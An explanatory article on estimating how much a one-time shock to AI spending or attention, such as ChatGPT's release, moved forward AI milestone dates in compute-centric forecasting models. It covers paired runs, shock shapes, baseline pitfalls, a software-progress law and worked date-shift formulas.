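# Simulating how a spending or attention shock shifts AI arrival dates

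## What a counterfactual arrival date is and how the models produce one

A counterfactual arrival date is the date on which AI would reach some capability if a particular event had never happened, such as a product release that draws investors into AI and causes a one-time rise in spending. To estimate how much sooner the capability arrives because of the event, researchers can use compute-centric models, which forecast AI progress from spending on computation, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the rate at which better algorithms get more out of that computation.

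The milestone is the capability in question, for example AI able to do 99% of AI research tasks. The arrival date is when a run of the model first reaches the milestone. Economists call a sudden outside event a shock. The date shift is the arrival date without the shock minus the arrival date with it, so a positive shift means that the shock brought the date forward. If the milestone arrives in June 2033 without the shock and in March 2033 with it, the date shift is three months.

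Nobody can observe a date shift, because the arrival date without the event never occurs, and for most milestones of interest the arrival date with the event is still in the future. There is also no unaffected comparison group. AI laboratories depend on the same chip makers and many of the same investors, so a surge of funding that reaches one laboratory changes prices and plans for the rest.

Comparing forecasts from before and after the event doesn't help much, because forecasters change their numbers for many reasons. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 gave a median date of 2043 for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work. When John Crox put newer measurements into it in 2025, the answer became 2030, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. That thirteen-year shift came from correcting the inputs, so it doesn't measure the effect of any event.

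In a paired run, the modeller runs the same model twice with identical parameters, once with the shock and once without. Climate scientists similarly simulate the climate with and without human emissions to find how much warming the emissions caused. The researcher Ajeya Cotra released an early and influential model of AI timelines in her 2020 post *Draft report on AI timelines*. A reader commenting on the post compared her framework to climate models and ranked both above simply extending a curve.

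Comparing the two runs also makes the estimated gap between arrival dates less sensitive to some errors. An error in the milestone's assumed difficulty moves both dates, and if progress is steady, it moves them equally, so the gap stays the same, but an error in the assumed speed of progress changes the gap.

### The quantities

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 chip, which runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at about $30,000. That is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware. Big clusters cost more per FLOP because they also need cooling, power and fast connections between chips. An order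 of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so going from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP is four OOMs.

Training compute (C) is the number of FLOP used in one training run, and the models track the largest run to date. Research compute, or experiment compute, is what laboratories use for trial runs in search of better algorithms. More training compute directly strengthens the next big AI model. Research compute has a delayed effect, through the algorithms it helps people find. The two uses also compete for the same chips. Epoch AI has argued that laboratories could keep multiplying training compute by five a year for a year or two, even if total investment slowed, by giving training a larger share. That would make compute for experiments scarcer.

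Software efficiency (S) is how much useful training one FLOP does, relative to a base year. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, then S is 10 in 2025 on a 2020 base. Researchers measure it by comparing how much computation older and newer algorithms need to reach the same score on a task. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the most efficient 2019 system needed about 44 times fewer training FLOP than AlexNet, a 2012 system, to match AlexNet's score. Across the studies that *GATE* cites, the compute needed for a fixed score halves every 9 to 16 months, so S multiplies by 1.7 to 2.5 each year.

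### From dollars to a date

Effective compute (E) is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Since training compute is itself dollars times FLOP per dollar, Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy writes effective compute in the largest run as a product of three terms:

E = S × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent on the run)

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. A continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Suppose the dollars in the largest run double each year (0.69), FLOP per dollar rises 1.3-fold (0.26) and software efficiency rises 5-fold (1.61). The rates sum to 2.56, so effective compute, the product of the three, grows about 13-fold a year. Dollars and hardware together make physical compute grow 2.6-fold a year, which is an input growth rate (g) of 0.96. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D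 automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the same starting rates of 2.6 for physical compute and 5 for software. The split between dollars and hardware is illustrative.

A simulation reaches the milestone when effective compute, E, crosses a threshold, E\*. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and dividing that by E's continuous growth rate of 2.56 per year gives 3.6 years. A simulation that starts in January 2027 therefore has an arrival date of August 2030.

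The software rate is the shakiest of the three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets software growth on fixed tasks at 0.92 a year, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02. If dollars and hardware stay as in the example, the same threshold lies anywhere from three to almost seven years away:

| Software growth rate | S multiplies each year by | E multiplies each year by | Years until E = 10,000 × today |
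|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.92 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.61 | 5.0 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 2.02 | 7.5 | 20 | 3.1 |

Division works only while the growth rates stay constant. They change in the full models, so a computer simulates the world in small time steps. At each step of Davidson's model, the program multiplies the three terms to get E, looks up what share of tasks AI can do at that E, and calculates how much that share speeds up research and raises GDP. It then updates software, hardware and spending for the next step.

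Davidson estimated the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He put the gap at 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which would take 8 years to cross at an average of 0.5 OOMs a year. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully raised the estimate to about 12 years, and adding AI's contribution to research then lowered it to about 5.

### Where the models come from

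*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford that compute. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added the feedback from AI helping with AI research. Epoch AI's *GATE* (March 2025) made investment depend on AI's economic returns. The AI Futures Model (December 2025) anchors its threshold to the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and METR's model (February 2026) reduced the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. *TasteVal* (2026), a paper on how well AI systems choose experiments, runs the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with parameter settings from 16 August 2026.

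Later data suggest that the early models underestimated growth in effective compute. Cotra and Davidson had it growing about 3.6 times a year. Crox, using Epoch AI's data, got 10.7 times a year, from multiplying growth of 3.6 times in physical compute by 3.0 times in algorithms. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which the forecasts had put at about 30% a year and the data showed to be about 200%. Astral Codex Ten traces this error to Cotra's main source, the AlexNet comparison. Matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with little room for improvement, while harder tasks at the frontier had far more. Bio Anchors required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes some 22 years at 3.6 times a year and under 12 years at 10.7 times.

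### Where the threshold comes from

Cotra estimated E\* from biology. On one of her hypotheses, training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. On another, it takes as much as all nervous systems performed during evolution. The medians, in Epoch AI's summary of the report, are about 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. She combined these and four intermediate hypotheses into a single weighted distribution, stated in FLOP with 2020 algorithms so that later software progress could count as a multiplier. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP to train a model that can do all cognitive tasks and 10³² for one that can do a fifth of them.

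METR's model starts from the share of AI research tasks that AI can already automate. That share follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, E. The curve's midpoint is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and a parameter, v, sets its steepness. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes 99 raised to the power 1/v times as much effective compute. Kwa allows 1/v to lie between 1.5 and 4.2, so the multiple runs from about 1,000 to about 240 million. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the increase takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years. Forecasters who agree on spending and software progress could therefore still differ by about five years on when AI reaches 99% automation, because they assume different values of v.

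Running a trained model for longer can also replace some training. *GATE* treats 1 to 2 OOMs of extra computation at the time of use as equivalent to about 1 OOM of training computation, up to a limit. Davidson thought this might shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. In models that include this tradeoff, the largest training run can be well below E\* when the milestone arrives.

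### The assumption that the threshold exists

All of this depends on the strong assumption that enough effective compute would be sufficient to train the AI in question. Davidson assumes that, with the ideas of 2020 and two to five years for experts to experiment and design the training run, some amount of compute, possibly enormous, would have been enough to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. New algorithms then only reduce the physical compute needed. Without this assumption, the models have no fixed threshold E\* to cross and no way to convert spending into a change in arrival date.

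The evidence for it is decent. Model performance improves regularly as training compute grows, and several methods that took off in the 2010s had existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to Bio Anchors that the decisive advance might be a new paradigm that nobody could express as a multiplier on old methods. He compared it to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that no such shift had happened so far and that the measured trends had mostly held. That is some support, but it covers only progress to date.

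"Software efficiency" may also mix two things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates growth in efficiency on fixed tasks (the 0.92 above) from growth in the length of task that AI can complete, which it puts at 1.93 a year, with a bit under half of that due to software. Doing last year's tasks with less compute is not obviously the same as getting closer to tasks no model can do. *GATE* lists as a limitation that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension. Effective compute also leaves out data.

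If a milestone depends on an idea that extra money doesn't bring any sooner, a compute-centric model will still convert the money into effective compute and produce a positive date shift, even though the true shift is near zero. If extra attention brings in people who find the idea early, the model's estimate will be too small.

### Forecasting tools in a different job

These models were built to predict when things would happen. Kwa built his to forecast when AI will automate AI development, Davidson built his to estimate the speed of the transition, and *GATE* simulates the economy around it. *GATE* mentions the counterfactual effect of policies, but only as a possible extension. The models are imprecise even as forecasting tools. Small changes to the biological estimates can move the predicted date by decades, according to a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting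 and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on the grounds stated in his title, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

The models' original purpose also explains what they lack. In METR's model, the user supplies compute and the research workforce as fixed series, which nothing inside a run can change. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI can do about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake up", and he describes his treatment of investment as makeshift. Neither model has an input for a product launch or a burst of press coverage. To estimate a date shift, the user has to decide how the event changed spending, for how long, and compared with what, and then write that into the inputs by hand.

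## Specifying the shock and the baseline

The models take computing power and research staff either as yearly values or as a starting level and a growth rate. A paired run needs two versions of these inputs, and the shock is the difference between them.

Suppose inputs grow 2.6-fold a year and an event raises them by up to 20%. That 20% can enter the numbers in four ways.

- In a pulse, inputs rise for a while and then return to the old path. Investors might pour money in for a year and then lose interest.
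- In a step, inputs rise by 20% for good and then grow at the old rate from the higher level.
- In a temporary change of growth rate, inputs grow 3.12-fold for one year, then 2.6-fold again. They end up where the step would have put them, a year later.
- Bringing an event forward by d months means that it would have happened anyway, d months later, with the same effect. The two versions differ only during those d months, so this is a step that lasts d months.

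| Shape | Extra inputs after 3 months | After 9 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse lasting one year | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Step | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Faster growth for one year | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Event brought forward by 6 months | 20% | 0% | 0% |

With the last shape, it is easy to move everything else forward by mistake. A product coming out three months early doesn't mean that all later AI spending will also come three months early. If inputs grow 2.6-fold a year, moving the whole path forward by three months means 27% more inputs in every later year, which is a large increase.

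A pulse in spending also differs from a pulse in computing power, because the chips keep running after the pulse ends. Suppose the computing power that companies buy grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips. The last twelve months' purchases then make up 60% of the installed stock, so buying 20% more for one year leaves the stock 12% larger. As the rest of the stock grows, the extra chips add only about 5% a year after the pulse ends and less than 1% after three years, even though they are all still running.

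### From attention to inputs

Press coverage changes a simulation only if it brings in dollars, researchers or firms. Dollars are the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to overcount. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* (2024) lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the most significant investments of 2023. Suppose frontier research (research on the most capable models) would have had $20 billion that year without the deal. The deal then appears to raise funding by 50%, but several adjustments lower that figure.

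| Discount, applied in order | Extra dollars per year | Rise in frontier research spending |
|---|---|---|
| None: the headline figure, all in one year | $10.0B | 50% |
| OpenAI spends it over two years | $5.0B | 25% |
| Half would have come anyway | $2.5B | 12.5% |
| A fifth comes out of other frontier research | $2.0B | 10% |
| Half pays for things other than capability research | $1.0B | 5% |

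The last discount follows the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, in which half of compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The other percentages are illustrative.

If the same money had gone to start-ups that build applications on existing models, the shock would be smaller still. If the start-ups pay a fifth of their money to the laboratories to use those models, and the laboratories put half of that into research, only $0.2 billion of the $2.0 billion reaches research, a 1% rise. Revenue from the applications might still attract more investment later.

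The baseline has to cover the same kind of spending as the shock. HPCwire's *Exciting Updates From Stanford HAI’s Seventh Annual AI Index Report* (2024) gives $95.99 billion for private investment in all of AI in 2023. The remaining $1 billion is 1% of that total, although frontier research spending rose 5%. A baseline for computing power has to match too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs other companies' models and systems such as those that rank posts and adverts. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for the world total in 2025, so a series for the whole industry can understate growth at the leading laboratories.

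It is harder to establish how much of the money was new. *The 2024 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2024), an annual survey of AI data, shows funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) rising nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Total private AI investment fell about 7% in the same year, so generative AI gained about $22 billion while everything else lost about $29 billion. Investors may have moved their money from other AI companies, in which case ChatGPT added nothing to the total. But total investment had already fallen more sharply in 2022, and the rest of the field might have kept shrinking anyway, in which case most of the $22 billion was new. Data from 2023 alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The distinction matters less for frontier research, because money that moves from a medical-imaging company to OpenAI is new to frontier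 research either way.

Research labour increases later than spending. The share of American job postings that were for AI positions fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports an AI hiring index whose median across 27 countries was −4.32 in 2023 and 6.80 in 2024. Part of that rise is a recovery from a decline after 2020, and according to the paper, figures based on shares show people changing jobs within the workforce rather than growth in the total. New recruits also take time to become productive. If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers and each does half as much as an experienced colleague in the first year, research labour rises by 5% that year.

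Investors funded 1,812 new AI companies in 2023, 40.6% more than in 2022. New firms need separate treatment because the milestone dates in the models depend on the size of the largest training run. A billion dollars invested in one laboratory can make that run bigger, but the same sum split among ten new firms may not. New firms could still affect the dates by publishing ideas that the leaders adopt or by pushing the leaders to spend more.

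### A baseline that already contains the shock

METR's forecast that AI will automate 99% of AI research around 2032 depends on current rates of growth in compute and algorithms. Those rates already reflect any effect ChatGPT had on investment. If an analyst uses such a forecast as the baseline without ChatGPT and then adds investment to represent ChatGPT's effect, the simulation counts that effect twice.

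Suppose inputs would have been 100 without the event, and the event raised them by 10%, so the measured value is 110. The correct paired run compares 110 with 100. An analyst who forgets that the data already include the shock will apply the 10% again and compare 121 with 110. The ratio is still 1.1, so in a model with steady growth the date shift is still right, though both arrival dates are wrong. In a model where AI speeds up its own development, the shift will usually be wrong too. Comparing 121 with a pre-event forecast of 100 is worse, because it treats a 10% shock as a 21% shock.

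Growth rates can cause a bigger error. New AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford's 2026 index, says total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure is higher partly because it covers the 2023 surge. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

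A modeller who projects 3.3-fold annual growth for five years ends with four times as much compute as one who projects 2.5-fold growth. If training compute follows total capacity, the milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and software efficiency grows fivefold a year, the milestone arrives in 3.3 years at the first rate and 3.6 years at the second. Extrapolating a one-year surge as a permanent trend therefore moves the date about four months earlier, which may be more than the event itself moved it.

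To avoid this, the analyst can use the measured series for the run with the event and subtract the event's effect to get the series for the run without it. If the simulation starts in 2026 and the event happened in 2022, the subtraction lowers the starting values, so the run without the event begins with fewer chips, lower software efficiency and perhaps fewer researchers.

Another option is to fit the baseline only to data from before the event, but the trends in that data are uncertain. In a February 2022 paper, Epoch AI found slower growth in the training compute of large models between 2016 and 2022. It later changed its definition of a frontier model, and the new definition gave noticeably faster growth.

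The baseline also needs a path for future spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* covers the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It puts their capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on buildings and equipment, at $777 billion in 2026 and forecasts between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* puts past growth at 70% a year, and extending that from $777 billion gives about $6.5 trillion in 2030. A 20% step shifts arrival dates more on Vanguard's flat path, because the run without the shock takes longer to make up the difference when inputs grow slowly.

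### ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several data series could reflect its effect, and they moved at different times. The Nvidia row uses Epoch AI's compilation of the company's revenue from AI processors, in fiscal years that begin in February. The 2024 figure for generative AI comes from Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025).

| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Source |
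|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | $159B | $154B | $241B | Vanguard |
| Nvidia's compute revenue | $11.3B | $38.9B | $102.3B | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in generative AI | about $3B | $25.2B | $33.9B | Stanford HAI |
| AI hiring index, median country | −4.93 | −4.32 | 6.80 | *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* |

Hyperscaler capex fell slightly in the first year after ChatGPT's release, so an analyst using it to measure ChatGPT's effect would find none. Nvidia's compute revenue more than tripled in almost the same period. Other customers bought some of those chips, but the hyperscalers probably also cut other spending to pay for them. Their capex includes much that has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's, for example, covers trucks, warehouses and a satellite business (Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*).

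Computing power, with a lag, is therefore the better series to alter. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter use about one quarter after they are sold, so chips bought in spring 2023 could help research from that summer. Changes to the research workforce probably belong in 2024 or later. Part of the 2023 surge in computing power came from Nvidia's H100, a much faster chip that had just launched and would have sold even without ChatGPT.

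The size and shape of the shock both depend on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Suppose nothing else would have set off the surge, and new capacity would have grown 2.5-fold in 2023 instead of sixfold. By the end of that year, new capacity was then 2.4 times the baseline. Growth since then has been 2.5-fold a year in both cases, so the ratio has stayed the same and the shock is a lasting step of 140%.

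Now suppose that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, would have set off the same surge three and a half months later. The gap in new capacity then grows to 29% by the time the delayed surge begins, stays there until the actual surge ends, and closes by spring 2024. Under this assumption, the same data give a shock that is about a fifth as large and temporary. The gap would peak at 55% with a six-month delay and 140% with a one-year delay, though even in the latter case it would close a year after the actual surge ended.

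Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives reasons to think the surge was coming anyway. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch designs. Huge amounts of digital text were ready for training, and most office work had already moved to computers. OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. But GPT-3 had been available since 2020 without starting a similar surge, so these conditions could evidently go unexploited for some time. A delayed surge looks more likely than no surge, but the length of the delay is a guess, and the size of the shock depends heavily on it.

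Later spending booms need to be explained separately from the release of ChatGPT. Five large technology companies spent $230 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). By then, AI revenue had grown at least as fast as investment. Attributing all of that spending to ChatGPT would include the spending prompted by products that have earned money since.

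### Why the milestone matters

Each date shift applies to one milestone, and some milestones come too early for the shock to affect them. Money that arrived in 2023, for example, couldn't have brought forward the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had already finished. A model that covers several milestones, as Davidson's does, can produce a separate shift for each.

A shift in arrival dates can also shrink from one milestone to the next. The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* runs from an Automated Coder, AI that can take over a laboratory's programming, to AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

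Suppose an event brings the Automated Coder forward by three months but leaves no extra compute behind. The laboratory then begins the next stretch three months earlier, when it has 29% less compute and does research 16% more slowly. The same amount of research separates the two milestones in both runs. Counting months from the original date of the Automated Coder, the later milestone therefore arrives at the month T for which

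2^(T/12) − 2^(−3/12) = 2^(18/12) − 1

The solution is T = 17, so the shift has shrunk from three months to one. If the event also left compute permanently 20% higher, the later shift would be about two months. In this scenario, more capable AI does research up to ten times as fast for the same compute, but the speedup applies to both runs.

The shift shrinks because compute grows with calendar time, regardless of AI's capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the same assumption, so a laboratory that starts some months late has more compute at each stage than one that starts on time. If investors instead spent more as AI became more capable, more of the three months would remain.

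### What a stated shift must specify

Nobody can check a claim such as "ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by two months" without knowing:

- the event, and the date from which it changed inputs;
- what would have happened without it, including whether something similar would have followed and how much later;
- which inputs change (world compute, the leading laboratory's compute or the research workforce), and by what percentage of their own baseline;
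- how long the change lasts, and whether inputs then return to the old path;
- what share of the headline money was new, and what share reached frontier research;
- which years of data the baseline uses, how the analyst removed the event from them, and how fast inputs grow after the data end;
- the milestone, and whether any laboratory can reach it or only a particular one;
- the model, and the parameter values that both runs share.

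## Estimating the shift by hand

If spending doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes, the date shift can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic once the shock is expressed as a change in inputs. Extra inputs go to research as well as larger training runs, so the calculation must include a rule for how research improves software efficiency.

### The software law

Most of the models use the same rule:

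S'/S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S'/S is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency. R is research input (staff and research compute combined), in units chosen so that the equation needs no constant.

The exponent λ measures how well research scales when more people and chips work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research input doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because teams working in parallel repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same research produces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of easy gains AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data. METR's model has λ between 0.8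 and 1 and β between 0.3 and 1, which Kwa describes as educated guesses.

The economist Charles Jones proposed the law in 1995 to explain productivity in whole economies, and others have since applied it to farming, medicine and computer hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways to fit it to data. They warn that in practice there may be no measure of research input that fits the data significantly better than assuming research input has no effect. So the law is a reasonable assumption with weak statistical support, and its exponents are hard to estimate for any particular field.

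The law has an exact solution, which makes hand calculation possible. Multiplying both sides by S^β and rearranging shows that S^β rises at the rate β × R^λ. Over any period, then:

S^β at the end − S^β at the start = β × (the sum of R^λ over the period)

S^β is therefore a running total of research, with λ discounting the duplicated part. A year of extra research permanently adds a fixed amount to this total, but the total keeps growing, so that amount matters less and less.

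If research input grows at a steady rate g, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate too. S'/S stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as S^β, which means λ × g equals β times the growth rate of S, so software efficiency grows at (λ/β) × g a year. With λ = β = 1 and inputs growing 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency also grows 2.6-fold a year.

### From a lead to a date

A shock leaves effective compute somewhat higher than it would have been. To turn that lead into time, divide it by the speed at which effective compute is growing:

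date shift ≈ Δln E at arrival ÷ growth rate of ln E at arrival

Here Δln E is the natural logarithm of the ratio of E with the shock to E without it. By the same reasoning, a runner who is 100 metres ahead and covers 5 metres a second finishes 20 seconds early.

Suppose a shock leaves effective compute 10% higher when the milestone arrives, so that Δln E is 0.095. If physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, ln E grows by 2.56 a year and the date shifts by 14 days. If software's log growth rate is instead 0.92 a year, the lower estimate for fixed tasks, the date shifts by 19 days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses recent estimates that software improvements double the efficiency of training compute about every 4.5 months, a log growth rate of 1.85 a year. The shift is then only 12 days, because the same gain in effective compute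 takes less time to achieve when growth is faster.

The milestone's units don't matter. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI system completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. That figure scales down the lead and the speed equally, so it cancels. They tested the relationship on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while training compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a similar slope in both families. Two families are limited evidence, as they acknowledge, but the date-shift rule requires only that a longer horizon always takes more effective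 compute.

The rule uses the lead and the growth rate at the time of arrival. Using the lead from the year of the shock gives the wrong answer if it later grows or fades, and so does using today's growth rate if growth slows before the milestone. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then falls to 2-fold in 2030 and declines gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058.

### A lasting step

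Suppose all inputs rise by a proportion s and stay that much higher, while everything continues to grow at the rate g. Inputs that are 5% higher today are simply the inputs that the world would otherwise have had a little later. At a growth rate of g, that wait is ln(1+s)/g years. The new input path is therefore the old one moved earlier by that amount, and since everything that depends on inputs moves with them, so does the milestone:

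date shift = ln(1+s) ÷ g

At 2.6-fold growth, g is 0.9555. A 5% step shifts the arrival date by 0.0488 ÷ 0.9555 = 0.051 years, or 19 days, and a 2% step shifts it by 8 days.

The formula does not contain λ, β or the threshold E\*. A step of s raises the logarithm of training compute by ln(1+s) and, once research has caught up, raises the logarithm of software efficiency by (λ/β) × ln(1+s). The total lead in ln E is therefore ln(1+s) × (1 + λ/β), and ln E grows at a rate of g × (1 + λ/β). Better returns to research increase the lead and the growth rate in the same proportion, so the exponents cancel when the date-shift rule divides one by the other.

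The date shift doesn't depend on the threshold, because the lead and the speed are the same at every level of E. Forecasters who disagree by orders of magnitude about how much compute a milestone needs should agree on the date shift from a lasting step, as long as they expect inputs to be growing at the same rate when the milestone arrives.

Because that rate matters a great deal, the table gives the shift for three steps at four growth rates. The first rate is roughly the current growth rate of the world's AI chips, and the other three come from METR's compute path.

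| Inputs multiply each year by | 2% step | 5% step | 20% step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 6 days | 15 days | 56 days |
| 2.6 | 8 days | 19 days | 70 days |
| 2 | 10 days | 26 days | 96 days |
| 1.25 | 32 days | 80 days | 298 days |

The right divisor is the growth rate of compute. Suppose again that spending in dollars doubles each year while compute grows 2.6-fold. A 5% rise in spending buys about 5% more compute, if it doesn't push up chip prices, and baseline compute grows that much in 19 days. Dividing by the growth rate of spending instead, which is an easy mistake, would give 26 days.

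The inputs actually grow at different rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that research input grows at the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. The paper collects estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold, and that researcher salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third on staff, research input grows between 2.8- and 3.2-fold a year, and a 5% step in all inputs shifts the date by 15 to 17 days. Averaging matters more later in METR's model, where the research workforce grows only 10% a year after 2029. If compute is then doubling each year and labour has a quarter of the weight, the 5% step shifts the date by 29 days instead of 26 (with λ = β = 1).

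### How long the step takes to work

The step formula assumes that software has caught up with the higher inputs. On the day the step begins, training compute can rise at once, but the running total of research is still what it was. T years later, the fraction of the full shift that has appeared is:

[1 + (λ/β) × (1 − e^(−λgT))] ÷ (1 + λ/β)

With λ = β = 1, a milestone that arrives immediately after a 5% step comes about 9 days early, because only the compute half of the lead exists at that point. A milestone that arrives a year after the step comes 15 days early, and one that arrives three years after comes 18 days early.

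The gap closes at the rate λg. At 2.6-fold growth and λ = 1, it halves every 8.7 months. At λ = 0.8, the lower end of METR's range, it halves every 10.9 months. Whitfill and colleagues likewise put the half-life of convergence to the steady path at "on the order of months" and ignore the transition in their forecasts. That is reasonable for a milestone several years away, but the step formula overstates the shift for one that arrives within a year or so of the shock.

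### A pulse

In a pulse, inputs return to their old path after D years. Training compute is then no longer higher, and the only lasting effect comes from the extra research done during the pulse.

With λ = β = 1 and inputs growing 2.6-fold a year, the running total of research also grows 2.6-fold a year, so the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/2.6, or 62%, of the total. A 5% pulse lasting that year raises the total, and therefore software efficiency, by 5% of 62%, or 3.1%. Since ln E grows by 1.91 a year, the time saved is ln(1.031)/1.91 = 0.016 years, so a milestone that arrives just after the pulse ends comes 6 days early.

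A year later, the total has grown another 2.6-fold while the extra research is the same size as before, so the lead has shrunk to 1.2%. After five years it is 0.03%. For a small pulse of size s, the software lead t years after the end is approximately:

Δln S ≈ (λ/β) × s × (1 − e^(−λgD)) × e^(−λgt)

The lead from a pulse decays at the rate λg, the same rate at which a step's shift builds up, since a pulse is a step up followed by an equal step down.

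| Milestone arrives, counted from the start of the shock | Shift from a lasting 5% step | Shift from a 5% pulse lasting one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, just after the pulse ends | 15 days | 6 days |
| 2 years | 17 days | 2 days |
| 3 years | 18 days | 21 hours |
| 4 years | 18 days | 8 hours |
| 6 years | 19 days | 1 hour |

Both columns use 2.6-fold growth and λ = β = 1. Across METR's ranges for the two exponents, the pulse shifts the arrival date by 4 to 9 days for a milestone due when the pulse ends, and by one to four hours for one due five years later. For any plausible exponents, a small, temporary rise in inputs has little effect on when a distant milestone arrives, so long as inputs keep growing this fast and nothing else changes in response.

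A researcher who learns something a year early keeps the knowledge, but the field would have learned it within months, because research input is growing so fast that each year's work far exceeds what came before. If input grew 1.25-fold a year instead, the lead would take about three years to halve.

The same formula applies to an event that would otherwise have happened later. Suppose a release raises inputs by 20%, and without it some other product would have caused the same rise six months later. The release then acts as a 20% pulse lasting half a year. It brings forward a milestone at the end of that half-year by about 14 days, and one five years later by about three hours.

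### A spell of faster growth

The third shape is a temporary rise in the growth rate. If inputs grow at g + h instead of g for D years and then return to g, they end up higher by a factor of e^(hD). From then on the path is the same as after a step with ln(1+s) = hD, so the shift for a later milestone is:

date shift = hD ÷ g

Suppose compute and staff grow 3.3-fold for one year instead of 2.6-fold. Then h is 0.238, and the shift is 0.238 ÷ 0.9555 = 0.25 years, or three months. Growth is 25% faster during that year, so the year contains 15 months of growth at the usual rate.

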